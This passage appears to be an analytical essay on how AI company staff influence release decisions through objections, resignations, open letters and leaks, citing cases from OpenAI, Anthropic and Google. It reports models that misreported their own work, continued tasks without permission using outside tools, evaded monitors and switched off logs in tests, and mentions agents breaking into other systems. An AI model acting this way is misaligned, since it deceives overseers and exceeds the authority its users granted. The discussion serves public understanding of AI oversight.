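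According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, tests found that the update was better than earlier models at complex tasks and writing, but worse at doing what the user intended. It didn't always report honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also sometimes continued a task without permission, using outside tools and services even though this could be dangerous. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways and was less inclined to avoid work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

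This case gives the best grounds of the three for crediting people inside the company. Researchers raised concerns before the decision, Jain publicly cited similar concerns as the reason for it, and test results supported them. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for the same explanation, that the model had missed safety standards.

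The alternative explanations are weaker than for adult mode. The model was good at the work customers would have paid for, so it was not a technical failure in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models that month, but said the pause did not affect GPT-6.1. The best alternative is probably that executives feared embarrassment, since OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems and a new model that ignored the limits of its authority would have been awkward to launch. But they would have had no reason to fear this without the researchers' test results.

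OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling the update. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of reviving GPT-6.1. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 sometime in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

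It isn't clear that GPT-6.2 fixed the faults of GPT-6.1, the model it replaced. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work, which resembles the dishonest reporting that had counted against GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests. GPT-6.2 may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Outsiders can't tell without both models' scores on the same tests.

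OpenAI's post of 18 November describes separate reviews for internal use and public release. If OpenAI already held these reviews, GPT-6.1 may have passed the one for internal use and failed the one for public release. In that case, OpenAI's staff could still have used the model after the public release was cancelled.

### What gives an objection force

Objections can affect different parts of the earlier release rule, which weighs the benefit B against the expected harm, p × L.

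A measured result changes p, or at least makes a low p harder to defend. An executive can attribute a tester's view that a model seems untrustworthy to her temperament, but if the model did worse than its predecessor on the same test, he has to explain why the test doesn't matter. They also don't have to agree on how much dishonesty is too much, since the company has already sold a more honest model. Even so, a bad result doesn't guarantee a delay. OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

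The investors who objected to adult mode were questioning its benefit, B. If they persuade an executive that the benefit is 0.2 instead of 1, the earlier threshold of 2% falls to 0.4%. An executive who puts the risk at 1% will then side with the safety staff, even though his estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Similarly, an employee who can't persuade her managers that a feature will harm users may still persuade them that it will lead to lawsuits and earn very little.

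A written threshold mainly changes who bears the burden of proof, as it did for Astra. Google's reviewers had no such rule to cite when they advised against launching Bard. But each company still decides when its threshold applies, so outsiders could not tell whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached the Critical threshold.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that a company can also hold back a model without a binding rule. In February 2026, it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while careless ones carried on. Two months later, it held back Mythos Preview anyway. When it released a safer version in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The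 public accounts don't mention an employee having to persuade executives to hold the model back. Staff may need a binding threshold only when their leaders aren't already worried.

### Why companies publicise restraint

A sceptic could say that these companies announce delays because doing so helps them. A company that says its model may be too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios first, while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and the government was deciding how to review new models.

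OpenAI has also changed its account of its past caution. In a 2025 safety post, it essentially conceded that the fears that led it to withhold GPT-2 were overblown, according to Fortune (2025). It attributed its caution to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. A company's explanation of why it held something back may therefore be unreliable.

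One way to judge restraint is by its cost. A company that cared only about its image would still delay a product if the good publicity was worth more than the lost sales, so a delay that costs little is weak evidence of its motives. Cancelling GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI fairly little. The August slowdown seems to have been expensive, because research projects sat idle and monitoring cost a lot, although the figures come from OpenAI itself. Publicity is least plausible as a motive in the case of adult mode, because the news came from the Financial Times and OpenAI had little to gain from a story about failed age checks and illegal content.

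Self-interest and sincere concern can also lead executives to the same decision. An employee who wants a delay can remind them how much a scandal would cost, and their motive for agreeing matters little to her. But executives who delay for the sake of appearances may stop doing so when the market changes. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, saw the August pause as a positive sign and said that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

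These cases also can't show how often objections succeed. Suppose staff object to 100 releases and the company stops ten of them. If all ten become public, along with nine of the 90 failed objections, outsiders will see ten successes in 19 cases, or 53%, when the true rate is 10%. The error would be smaller if the company quietly stopped eight of the ten before anyone outside had heard of the product, because outsiders would then see two successes in 11 cases, or 18%.

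OpenAI announced adult mode months before abandoning it, and reporters knew that Astra and its update were coming, so the company could hardly have stopped any of the three unnoticed. Objections to products unknown outside the company are much easier to miss. If a manager tells a tester in conversation that the result she saw in 4 of 50 runs is probably noise, and she decides not to put her objection in an email, there will be no record of it.

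## Resignations and collective letters

If a tester objects in writing to a model's release and the company releases it anyway, she can resign or look for colleagues who will object with her.

### The price of leaving

An employee who resigns gives up her say in later decisions. She won't see the next set of test results or take part in the next release review. But she can say things in public that would have got her fired, as long as she respects any confidentiality agreement.

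Resigning also makes an employee more believable. If she gives up $2 million in unvested shares, and fame is worth perhaps $200,000 to her, she probably didn't leave for the attention. The sacrifice is evidence that she is sincere, although she could still be wrong about the model. The evidence is weaker if a competitor immediately offers her the same pay.

Hirschman warned that the keenest critics leave first, and their departure can reverse a group's decision even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine people review a release, and each wants a delay if the chance of serious harm is above 2%. Five put it at 4% and four at 1%, so a majority favours delay. If two of the five had resigned over an earlier release, the vote would be four to three for going ahead. The company could hire equally worried replacements, but they may not want to join a team whose critics have just resigned.

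Threatening to resign doesn't weaken the safety team the way resigning can. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure on these companies works partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. But a threat that nobody ever carries out stops being credible, so a resignation can weaken the safety team while strengthening the bargaining position of the people who stay.

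### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

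Leike called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because the problem was so urgent, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. Hirschman described the same dilemma for people who leave over a public harm.

OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman publicly agreed that the company had more to do on safety, and later that month the board set up its Safety and Security Committee. The timing is consistent with a response to Leike's complaint, but his resignation was at most one of several causes of the committee's creation, since OpenAI was also training a new flagship model and facing a scandal over its exit agreements.

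By August 2024, seven other researchers and the co-founder John Schulman had also left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told the magazine that the company had lost about half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI. Rosie Campbell then resigned, saying the company's culture had changed since so many important colleagues left. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she thought she could do more from outside.

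Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, giving a competitor two experienced researchers. They lost their influence over OpenAI's releases but could still work on alignment.

### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He planned to study poetry.

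Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising revenue would tempt OpenAI to abandon its promises about the ads. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had said it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence answers.

Hitzig's objection is more useful to outsiders than Sharma's letter because they can check it. If ads start to affect the chatbot's answers, she was right. Sharma's letter may have been just as sincere, but it made no claim about Anthropic that the company could confirm or deny.

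Neither resignation is known to have changed a company decision. Around the time of the resignations, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Axios (2026) reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". He had moved to Anthropic only in May, believing it to be more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

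Before resigning, Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him "complicit in the race". In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

His departure did not shrink Anthropic's safety teams. It may have slightly slowed the work he considered dangerous, at least until the company replaced him. Hirschman's warning therefore applies less to him than to Leike.

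Other employees quickly spoke up. One at Anthropic wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Staff also urged executives to pause development.

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Coxon may have hastened the essay but probably didn't change Amodei's mind. Amodei had already signed the staff letter in July, the same month Altman said companies might have to pace development.

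On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which he thought might help in the short term but could not replace a slowdown. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reported that he also thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

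OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. She said companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that the models would stay under human control, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. OpenAI's remaining staff can now cite that standard to their managers.

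In November, in the week Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted. Without the pledge, critics could have pointed out that he stood to profit from the race he condemned. He gives up no money until he donates the equity, but breaking a public pledge would be embarrassing.

### David Robinson

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026. In his three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. A month before his departure became public, he had posted that things were changing by the day but that he didn't know "whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

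Robinson explained his resignation on 3 October in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding their faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. If he is right, each new model weakens one of the executives' best arguments for early release, which is that companies learn from it.

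Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, and to develop a "new science" for keeping autonomous systems under control, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared supports him, but the Hugging Face attack, which the company's precautions failed to prevent, supports Robinson. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, though that has no bearing on whether his argument is right.

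Nobody has linked a later change at OpenAI to his essay. The company published its safety report on GPT-6.2 in November without him.

A long list of departures isn't evidence of dissent by itself. Mint named ten other senior people who had left OpenAI in 2026, including the heads of ethics and safety systems but also the chief revenue officer and the chief marketing officer.

### Why colleagues wait for each other

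Employees are safer objecting together than alone. A company can easily dismiss one critic, but dismissing 300 could cripple it, so each employee has a reason to wait until enough colleagues have signed a letter. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

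Suppose ten colleagues are deciding whether to sign a public letter. Each will sign once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person signs unprompted, which is enough for the second to sign, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just taken out a mortgage, the first person still signs, but the letter gets no more signatures because everyone else is waiting for at least two.

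The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An executive who saw one signature would think that hardly anyone cared, and an executive who saw ten would think the team was united, even though the two groups have almost the same opinions.

Conditional signatures can fix this. Each colleague privately tells a trusted organiser how many others must sign with her, and the organiser publishes the letter only when everyone on the list has enough co-signatories. In the group that got stuck, nobody asked for more than nine co-signatories, which a list of all ten provides, so the organiser can publish all ten names at once.

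Anonymous signatures help in a different way, by making it less risky to sign. If the woman with the mortgage is willing to sign anonymously after one other person, her colleagues see two signatures, which is enough for the next person to sign, and others can follow. But they may give less weight to a name they can't see. If they count it as half a signature, the total is 1.5, the next person still wants two, and no one else signs. An organiser can reduce this problem by verifying that anonymous signatories work at the company.

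People who have resigned can also start the chain. The company can no longer dismiss them, so they may be willing to speak out when few or no others have, and this can make it easier for those who stay to speak.

### Project Maven

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

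The letter deserves much of the credit for Google's decision to give up the contract. It came before the decision, staff had complained about that specific contract, and no equally strong commercial reason for dropping it is known. The effect on the military was smaller, since the data company Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In early 2025, Google dropped the part of its principles that prohibited applications likely to cause harm.

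Later campaigns were less successful. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI opposed the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google and OpenAI still signed deals that let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful use".

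The dismissals may have made those who remained more reluctant to sign, but hundreds of people still did, so fear can't be the whole explanation. The government had also become more willing to punish a refusal. When Anthropic refused to accept similar terms without guarantees against those uses, the Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise. They are considering "research strikes" if Google refuses their demands, which include an independent ethics body. Staff would keep making small updates but avoid work that significantly improves products such as Gemini. Such a strike would put more pressure on Google than a letter, but the organisers would find it hard to tell who was really taking part.

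### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

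The list of signatories fits the threshold model well. Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the other named signatories from OpenAI had already left the company. According to OODA Loop, Kokotajlo said that several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May, before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that decision. Some of the letter's other ideas resemble protections that California later wrote into law. The letter probably helped publicise them, but many other people were lobbying for the same protections.

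### Pacing the Frontier

The letter of July 2026 had nearly a hundred times as many signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The organisers must have gathered most of them before publication, so nobody had to be seen signing first. Korbak and colleagues later counted 394 signatories from OpenAI, about a third of the total.

*Pacing the Frontier* made only one request, that the US support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz praised this wording as about the strongest that so many people would have signed. A milder request lowers everyone's threshold, Granovetter's term for how many others must join before a person will, but each signature then shows support for a weaker demand.

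The signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Schulman valued the letter for creating "common knowledge". Many employees had presumably worried in private, and each could see from the list how many others had too. They may have found it easier to speak out after Coxon resigned six weeks later.

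OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. His statement did not quite address the letter, which had asked for the means to slow down rather than a pause.

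The letter's clearest effect was on vocabulary. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, had coined the term "pacing", according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI used it in the title of its August post about slowing work on its models. The Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold better explain the slowdown itself.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group, which had begun as an unofficial side project, aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to quit also consider "how to use your leverage in staying", The Irish Times reported.

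The coalition is more general than the letters and had no single public demand at its launch. No executive is known to have responded to it, and no company decision can yet be traced to it. Unlike a letter, it can last, so it could collect conditional promises before a dispute begins, which would be hard to do in the nine days before a release. It could also concentrate on a few demands. Some AI workers joked that September that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, and executives may find letters easier to ignore as more appear.

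### Cheap endorsements and the 2023 precedent

Self-selected signatories can't stand in for a survey of staff, and the threshold model shows that even their number can mislead.

Another objection is that executives risk little by supporting a letter. Amodei lost nothing by signing a request to the government. His signature made it safer for his employees to sign, but it also made the letter less like dissent. In September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future took the danger seriously but warned the public not to trust the "AI bros" calling for a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Statement* (2026). New York Assemblymember Alex Bores complained that tech companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported.

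Anthropic faces a similar charge. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating, which would let the government halt the training of a model only if it proved to one particular court that there was an imminent risk and that no milder measure would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic has already been in a fight with the administration and may have good reasons to want tight limits on this power. Still, the details of such a bill are better evidence than a signature on a letter of how easily a company wants the government to be able to stop it.

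Staff pressure can also serve an executive. The letter that helped restore Altman in 2023 had more immediate effect than any of the later ones, because nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Right to Warn and *Pacing the Frontier* contained no such threat. The same threat would work for staff who wanted to stop a dangerous release, but they would need most of their colleagues to join them and other jobs to go to.

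Lovely expects even this power to fade. If AI systems learn to do AI research by themselves, companies will be able to replace their scarcest employees with computer chips, and a threat to walk out will matter much less.

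## How leaks to the press affect decisions

If a tester has objected without success, doesn't want to resign and can't find colleagues to sign an objection with her, she might send her test result to a reporter. The reporter can't postpone the release, so the leak will work only if publicity changes what the executives want to do.

### Who gains from a disclosure

In 1984, Stephen Hess, who studied the Washington press, sorted leaks by motive. Officials can leak to feel important, do a reporter a favour, settle a grudge, help or hurt a policy, test a reaction or expose an abuse. Pozen (2013) builds on this list in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a law review article on leaks of American national security secrets. Outsiders can rarely see a leaker's motive, though, so asking who stands to gain is often easier.

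A dissenter gains if the leak stops or changes a decision. The tester would be a dissenter, and many of the employees who told Axios in November 2026 that their companies' unreleased models were unsafe probably were too.

A faction gains if a leak damages a rival, but the rival may leak something in response. The unnamed person who defended Altman to The New Yorker after the 2023 fight helped Altman's side, but readers couldn't tell whether Altman had approved the remarks.

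Leaders can use a leak to test reactions to a plan without committing themselves to it. A company might let a reporter learn that it is considering selling a model only to vetted customers. If other customers are furious, the company can truthfully say that it hasn't decided anything. It is hard to prove that any AI company has done this, because an authorised disclosure of this kind looks like an unauthorised leak.

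Sometimes information gets out by accident. Some articles that look like the work of a leaker come from good reporters who pieced together public records and chance remarks.

Many disclosures fall between a leak and an authorised disclosure, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". At an AI company, a vice-president who has permission to talk to reporters about safety might mention an unpublished test score without asking anyone. She may not know whether her chief executive is annoyed or secretly pleased.

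### Why governments punish so few leaks

American law allows the government to prosecute almost any deliberate leak of classified information, and every modern president has condemned such leaks. Yet the government brought only about a dozen cases between 1917, when the Espionage Act was passed, and 2013. Pozen estimates that even among documented leaks, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment. In a survey from the 1980s, 42% of senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press.

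The usual explanation for why leakers are rarely punished is that they are hard to catch and that a trial could reveal more secrets. Pozen considers this incomplete, because agencies also seldom use easier penalties such as dismissal. He argues that leaders benefit from some leaks. The White House regularly plants stories through unnamed officials, and this works only if readers think such an official might be speaking without permission. If prosecutors caught every unauthorized leaker, readers would assume that all anonymous officials spoke for the president. Leaks also reassure the public that serious wrongdoing will come out eventually, and they let officials reach a president whose aides would otherwise block their message.

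This tolerance has limits, and a senior official who goes too far may be shouted at, dropped from meetings or moved to an obscure post. These penalties mean little to a junior employee who never attended the meetings, so she is more likely to face a formal investigation. In practice, junior employees are supposed to disclose nothing, while senior officials only have to avoid doing serious harm.

Pozen interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, mostly lawyers and nearly all anonymous. He concedes that he can't directly establish what many of the people involved intended. In a reply, the political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) argued that the legal and technological obstacles to stopping leaks are easy to underestimate, and that public opinion also restrains elected leaders.

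### Why a company is different

Pozen thinks some of his argument may apply to other institutions, and the double standard probably does. Executives at AI companies talk to reporters as part of their work and largely decide for themselves what is confidential, while a tester who did the same could lose her job.

A company faces fewer obstacles to punishing leaks than a government does. It can dismiss a suspected leaker within a day, on evidence that would not convict her in court, and she may forfeit her unvested equity.

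Executives also have less need than government officials to plant stories. Pozen's main example is the American drone campaign in Yemen, which unnamed officials described to reporters while the programme stayed classified. An official announcement could have embarrassed Yemen's government and exposed the programme to more legal scrutiny at home. A company can usually publish a blog post, as OpenAI did when it slowed work on Astra.

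Finally, a government with secret powers needs the continued trust of voters and legislators, so its leaders benefit when the public believes that secrets will come out. An AI company might earn a little of the same trust from regulators, but it also has competitors who could copy a leaked design. These differences suggest that companies will punish leaks more often than the government Pozen describes does.

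### From a published fact to a changed decision

The tester's leak can delay the release only if outsiders learn something definite from it. A report that the model switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs means little to readers who don't know how earlier models behaved, and a report that "some staff are worried" means even less.

After a leak, the company's leaders have to answer in public, though they can decline to comment or reply to a milder charge than the one in the article, as OpenAI did when employees told Axios that executives might put profit before safety.

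To change the decision, the leak also has to make going ahead worse for the company. The executive in the earlier example expected a net gain of 0.5 from the release. If the reaction from customers and regulators reduces that gain by 0.2, he will still release. Even a loss of 0.8 will change his mind only if a delay would avoid most of it. If the leak has already ruined the company's reputation and a delay won't repair it, he has no new reason to wait.

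Lastly, people inside the company have to use the argument the leak gives them. A manager who lost the debate about the log can now point to angry customers. But she may keep quiet if she fears her bosses will think she was the leaker.

If each of these four steps had a 60% chance of succeeding, the leak would change the decision only 13% of the time. At 90% each, it would do so 66% of the time. The steps aren't independent, since a shocking fact makes all of them easier, but a leak that is weak at several will usually fail.

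### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest success is the publication of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April, refused to sign one. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), which was most of his wealth.

Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. They had to sign to keep their equity, as Futurism also reported. The ban on acknowledging the agreement helped keep it secret. Kokotajlo hadn't signed, so he could say publicly what he might lose by refusing.

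Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that staff had been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month, and invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him.

On 22 May, Vox published some of the hundreds of pages of documents it had obtained. The documents showed that in two cases the company had given departing employees seven days to sign or risk their equity. Business Insider highlighted the incorporation papers that Altman had signed on 10 April 2023 for the holding company that handled the equity. They contained passages giving the company almost unlimited power over former employees' shares. Altman's signature made his denial much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered those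 passages.

That same day, Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that the exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

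The reversal may have had other causes. If Altman was right about the paperwork, OpenAI had begun to change it before the first article appeared. The company also faced several other scandals that month, including the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers and the broken promise to the Superalignment team, as Fortune (2024) recounted. Executives may have wanted to end at least one quickly.

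The best evidence that the leak mattered is that OpenAI's offer to former employees changed within five days. On Saturday, a worried former employee had to approach Altman individually. By Thursday, after Vox had published the documents and staff had questioned the executives, the company was writing to former employees itself and releasing most of them. Altman said the company had already been correcting the paperwork for weeks, so that work doesn't explain the change.

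The leak had several advantages. Anyone could read the documents, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss them as the claims of a disgruntled source. The demand was narrow, and people who disagreed about the dangers of AI could agree that a company shouldn't threaten to take back pay someone had already earned. OpenAI also had little to lose by meeting the demand, because it said it had never used the power it was giving up. Current employees held equity too, so even those who never thought about catastrophe had a personal reason to press the executives.

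A leaked test result would rarely have these advantages. Experts would argue about what it meant, and a delay could cost the company months of revenue. But the reversal helped later dissent by freeing many former employees to criticise OpenAI under their own names.

### The reports about Q*

On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its two anonymous sources called the letter one of several factors in the dismissal. Some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough because its model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and the staff who had supposedly written it didn't respond.

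A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. One of the Reuters sources said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the message, from Mira Murati, had only alerted staff to certain press stories without commenting on their accuracy.

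The Q* project almost certainly existed. A week later, Altman declined to comment on what he called "that unfortunate leak", and in July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* was the earlier name of a project to improve the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The letter's existence and importance are much more doubtful, since WilmerHale's review and Toner's testimony both attributed Altman's dismissal mainly to distrust of him.

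The reports are not known to have changed any decision at OpenAI. Outsiders had no letter or test results to examine, and even readers who believed the reports couldn't have said what the company should do next. The claim still resurfaced in February 2024, when Musk's lawsuit cited Q* as a possible human-level AI "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't confirm first-hand.

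### The exposure of Anthropic's Mythos plans

In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had left unpublished files in an unsecured data store. Two outside researchers examined the files at Fortune's request, and one counted nearly 3,000. Quartz reported that Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring an external publishing tool and closed off access after Fortune called.

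One file was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed it was testing the model with a few customers and called it "a step change" in performance.

An accident is by far the most likely explanation for the leak, though the files advertised a powerful product, which might raise suspicion of a publicity stunt. The files also gave away details of a private event for chief executives, and there were two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A company planting a story would probably have chosen a name first. Within days, Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026).

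Outsiders learned a definite fact from the leak and Anthropic responded publicly, but the leak gave the company little reason to change its plans. The leaked draft already warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic said it was releasing the model cautiously. Its refusal in April to offer Mythos Preview to the public largely followed that plan. The leak may have sped up the announcement, but nobody has shown that it made the company more careful about the release.

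### How to weigh anonymous accounts

Unlike the exit agreements and the Mythos files, most leaks are reported as claims from unnamed sources. The number of sources matters less than whether they learned the information independently.

Suppose a reader gives a surprising claim a 20% chance of being true before seeing any evidence. A typical source would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, perhaps because of a misunderstanding or a grudge.

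| Evidence | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No source | 20% |
| One source | 50% |
| Two independent sources | 80% |
| Three independent sources | 94% |
| Three sources who all heard it from one person | 50% |

Sutskever's memo may have the problem described in the last row, since several of its stories came from Murati. Readers can look for signs that sources are independent, such as having attended different meetings or working for different companies. An account from "a person who was in the room" is also stronger evidence than one from "a person familiar with the matter", who may have heard about it secondhand.

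Documents are better evidence still, if the reporter has seen them and explains what they contain. The employees' emails about monitoring at OpenAI, which reporters read, are therefore stronger evidence than the Q* letter, which Reuters only heard about. Even a real document can mislead if a source hands over one page of a long exchange, so it helps when the newspaper publishes the whole exchange.

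A source's motive doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason to look for what he left out. An ally of Altman might describe a board meeting accurately but omit that Altman lost his temper. A claim that hurts the source's own side deserves more trust. Readers should also be careful about guessing who the source was. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed deny being behind the leak about GPT-6 Astra's design.

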